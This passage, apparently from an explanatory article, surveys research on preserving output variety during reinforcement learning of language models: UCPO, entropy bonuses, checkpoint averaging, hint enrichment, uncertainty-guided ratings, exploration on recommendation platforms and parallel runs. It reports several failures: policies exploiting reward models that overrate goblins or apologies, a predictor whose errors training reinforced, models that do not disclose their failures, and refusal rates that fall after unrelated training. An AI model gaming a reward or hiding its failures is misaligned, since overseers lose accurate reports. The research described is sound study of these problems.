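All three models solved more problems when given 64 attempts, but the smallest lost two percentage points on single attempts. On the AIME 2024 competition, the larger DeepSeek model rose from 70% to 80% at 64 attempts. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems, and some of it could be luck.

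Lochab and colleagues also measured what share of the mathematical expressions in a correct answer appeared in no other correct answer to the same problem. This share rose by 45% on AIME problems, from 0.150 to 0.218, and by an average of 18% over all the benchmarks. These gains are better evidence of varied solutions than success at 64 attempts, although two answers can use different equations and still follow the same method.

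UCPO's weights depend on the probability of the exact text, which falls as the text gets longer, so they may reward length or odd wording as well as an unusual method.

### Why a general entropy bonus can fail

A simpler idea is to reward the policy for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over all possible outputs. If the bonus has weight *c* and correct answers earn a reward of 1, the best policy makes each correct answer exp(1/*c*) times as likely as each wrong one, or about 22,000 times as likely when *c* is 0.1.

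In Lochab and colleagues' toy policy, which has three correct outputs and 17 wrong ones, the correct outputs would then get 99.97% of the probability. With a million wrong outputs, the correct ones would get only 6%, and a language model can produce far more than a million wrong answers. A much smaller bonus would keep wrong answers rare, but it would also do less to oppose the collapse.

The entropy bonus also causes a problem on easy questions. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO produces no update, so the bonus acts alone and pushes probability towards wrong answers too.

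In tests on the smallest model, the best of four entropy bonus weights raised average success at 64 attempts from 81.85% to 82.04%, and another lowered it to 80.31%. A method that adds the bonus to each answer's advantage worked better, reaching 83.1% with the larger DeepSeek model, almost the same as UCPO.

### Averaging an early and a late model

Dang and colleagues tried to recover the variety that models lose while learning from example solutions. They averaged each parameter across two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), one from early in this training and one from the end. The method, WiSE-FT, requires no extra training.

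An identity helps to explain why variety matters for repeated attempts. The chance that two attempts at a random problem both fail is

(average error rate)² + variance of the error rate between problems

Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. If it tries one of them twice, it fails both times with probability 1/4. A second model always solves one problem and never the other. Its average success rate is the same, but if it tries a randomly chosen problem twice, it fails both times with probability 1/2. Training on examples made Dang and colleagues' models more accurate on average, but it also moved them towards always solving some problems and never solving others.

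The averaged models outperformed the late checkpoint when given a single attempt and the early checkpoint when given many. On a set of 500 maths problems, the averaged version of Gemma-2-2B did 5% to 7% better than the late checkpoint when a vote or a reward model chose among its attempts. Reinforcement learning starting from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data. Stopping training early or sampling more randomly increased variety but reduced accuracy.

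Averaging cannot remove a habit that both checkpoints share. If a phrase became entrenched by chance during the first pass through the data, the averaged model will probably use it too. Dang and colleagues also leave open how well the method works for larger models.

### Adding answers the model would rarely produce

A solution that never appears in the samples gains nothing from UCPO. Developers can supply it from outside, for instance by giving a model part of a worked solution as a hint and training on the answers it then finds. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how such enrichment changes the reward. Training acts as if it multiplied each answer's reward by

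probability with the hint / probability without the hint

In one example, a policy gives one correct answer 1% of the time and another 4% of the time. With hints, it gives them 10% and 2% of the time. An automatic check gives both answers a reward of 1, but training treats the first as worth 10 and the second as worth 0.5. The first answer therefore gets a chance to become established, much as a Kickstarter project does when it receives a planted donation.

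Kim and Barke tested enrichment on Qwen3-1.7B with three random seeds per method, using 500 hard maths problems that the model solved on about 2% of attempts. Ordinary training led for about the first 250 updates, then fell behind. When allowed many attempts at unfamiliar problems, the model solved fewer after 500 updates of ordinary training than it had before training, but more after 500 updates of enriched training. In a similar comparison, *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that solutions from outside helped, but imitating them too closely limited variety.

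Hints can also entrench the wrong answer. In one of Kim and Barke's simulations, the hints favoured an answer worth half the full reward, and training settled on it. Without hints, the policy learned to earn the full reward. This lock-in came from the hints rather than from luck, so it would recur in every run that used them.

Even good hints can exaggerate slight preferences. If the hints make every rewarded answer four times as common, this has the same effect as dividing β, the strength of the KL penalty, by four.

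Developers can correct for hints by multiplying each answer's contribution by the inverse of the ratio above. This restores the intended update on average but can make individual updates erratic, because an answer that the hints make rare is missing from most batches and dominates the few that contain it. In 256 simulated runs with batches of 16, over 80% of the corrected runs failed to reach a reward of 0.9, while all the runs without hints reached it. Kim and Barke's version of the correction makes updates steadier. Its gain over ordinary training was clear when the model had many attempts, but too small to distinguish from chance when it had only one.

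### Asking for ratings where the reward model is uncertain

A reward model may underrate a good answer because it has seen few ratings of similar ones. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, look for such gaps by adding 100 small networks to the reward model. The networks start with different random parameters and tend to disagree where ratings are scarce. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the system requests a comparison of the two answers on which the networks disagree most.

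Suppose all 100 networks predict that 51% of people will prefer "coffee" to "tea". Another rating would add little, since people are divided. If half of the networks predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is also about 50%, but a few ratings could show which half is right.

This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard training on 200,000. Some of that saving came from collecting ratings on the policy's current answers, because a version that did this but chose pairs at random also beat the standard method. The paper's forecast of a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters.

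Asghari and colleagues measured how often the simulated raters preferred the new model's answers, but not how varied those answers were. The method should correct chance gaps in the ratings better than errors that all the networks share. If every network overrated goblins, their scores would agree, and nothing would prompt the system to request a rating. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same weakness when they averaged several reward models.

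### Reserving places for new items

A platform with billions of videos, too many to show in random order, can reserve some places for new or neglected ones. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* describes a live experiment that did this for new items and items with few positive responses, picking ones that resembled what each user had liked before. As a result, more items passed a set number of positive responses within a week.

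*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports similar results from a month-long experiment on a platform with billions of users. More new items kept attracting clicks after they left the reserved place, and creators uploaded more. Users' short-term engagement fell slightly.

Other platforms offer less direct evidence:

- Pinterest improved its predictions for new posts. According to *Warmer for Less* (2025), users saved posts less than 28 days old between 2.5% and 7.9% more often, depending on the method, while saves of all posts changed by less than 0.3%.
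- The video app Kwai added quotas for new videos in Brazil. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a 2.1% rise in its measure for new videos and a 0.4% rise in time spent on the app, but Kwai added quotas based on viewing time and sharing at the same time.
- *The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which a platform drew its new and little-known posts from 10% of creators instead of 70%. Users engaged less with these posts, and the loss persisted throughout a two-month run.

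Together, these results show that neglected items can find an audience if a platform displays them, but not that the best items win. A short trial still leaves much to luck. Suppose people click on one song 20% of the time and another 10%. After ten views each, the better song has more clicks only 62% of the time. After 100 views each, the figure is about 97%, but this requires ten times as many views of songs whose appeal is still uncertain.

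### Refreshing the feedback model

A feedback model can also become less reliable as the policy changes. Training favours whatever the feedback model overrates, so the policy's answers may drift away from the examples on which that model was accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose better ways of building small language models. Testing every proposal would have cost too much, so they had another model, GPT-6 Sol, predict each proposal's benefit from the records of 100 real experiments. In one version of the training, the records stayed the same. In the other, the researchers periodically tested the proposals with the highest predicted benefits and added the results to the records.

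With fixed records, the predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time early in training but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. With refreshed records, its accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%.

One case resembles a runaway habit. The predictor with the initial records overrated a change to the training of NanoChat, a small language model, that made the model worse. With fixed records, the change's share of NanoChat proposals grew from 30% to 79%. The share fell to 8% after the first refresh added the change's real results. Because the error was in the predictor, retraining with a new random seed and the same records would probably have produced the same habit.

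Testing the highest-rated proposals also produced a larger average improvement than testing the same number at random (17.1 compared with 10.8 on Lin and colleagues' scale). The researchers suggest that the highest-rated proposals include the errors that training is about to reinforce.

These proposals had measurable results. To measure results in a chatbot, developers would need new human ratings, including some from people who rarely use the model and whose tastes it has not shaped.

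Some methods update the reward model without new human ratings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, and adapts the scoring to the policy's internal activity. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model using the policy's current answers. Without new human judgements, these methods could miss a fault that only people would recognise. OpenAI removed the reward behind the goblins only after people had noticed them.

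### Small parallel runs as an early test

Developers could train several small copies of a model and compare their outputs to look for arbitrary habits before anyone complains. If luck gives a habit an even chance of appearing in each run, all eight of eight runs will agree less than 1% of the time. A habit that appears in only a tenth of runs is harder to catch, and eight runs would miss it 43% of the time.

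Researchers already repeat runs for other reasons. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses 16 runs for each condition in its study of random rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards. With the accuracy reward, a measure of faithful reasoning was positive in two runs and negative in the third. Results differed more between runs than between the two rewards.

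*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) comes closest to a parallel-worlds test of a particular behaviour. The researchers studied whether models disclose their failures and found this behaviour unstable under reinforcement learning. Besides retraining with new seeds, they restored a model's complete state from the middle of a run and resumed training, changing only the randomness in its future samples.

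Developers could use the same technique to find out when a habit becomes fixed. They would save the model at several points during training and continue training from each one a few times. If the copies trained from update 100 develop different habits but those trained from update 300 all develop the same one, the habit probably became fixed by chance between those two updates.

The main obstacle to repeated training is cost. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) notes that testing one model many times is much cheaper than retraining it, so most of its results rely on a single model. The researchers also repeated one later stage of training from the same starting point, which is cheaper than full retraining but doesn't show the effects of chance in earlier stages. Training smaller versions of a model is cheaper too, but they may not develop the same habits as a large one.

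### When variety is the wrong aim

Lochab and colleagues defend equal probabilities partly because they limit the damage when a solution stops working. If a policy uses four solutions equally often and one stops working, it keeps 75% of its successes. If it uses one solution 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, losing the most-used solution leaves it with 30%.

But the argument assumes that all answers that pass the check are equally good. Giving more weight to rare correct answers can promote lucky guesses and clumsy methods as well as good methods that were neglected. This weighting works best when the check covers everything the developers care about.

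Variety also helps someone who can try many answers more than someone who sees only one. A programmer with automatic tests can generate 64 solutions and keep one that works. A person who gets a single answer from a chatbot relies on its single-attempt accuracy, which UCPO lowered in the smallest model.

Random variety also doesn't give each person what they want. A model that suggests coffee 51% of the time and tea 49% of the time, regardless of who is asking, will disappoint about half of its users. Preference matching would reproduce that split exactly, but remembering that a particular user prefers tea would help more.

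Developers want some behaviours to be the same in every answer. A model should always give the same dose for a medicine, for example, and always refuse dangerous requests. Training on an unrelated task can weaken this consistency. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes two versions of a model that learned to find greatest common divisors about equally well. After this training, the refusal rate fell by 6 percentage points in the version that had seen safety material late in its pretraining, and by 17 points in the other.
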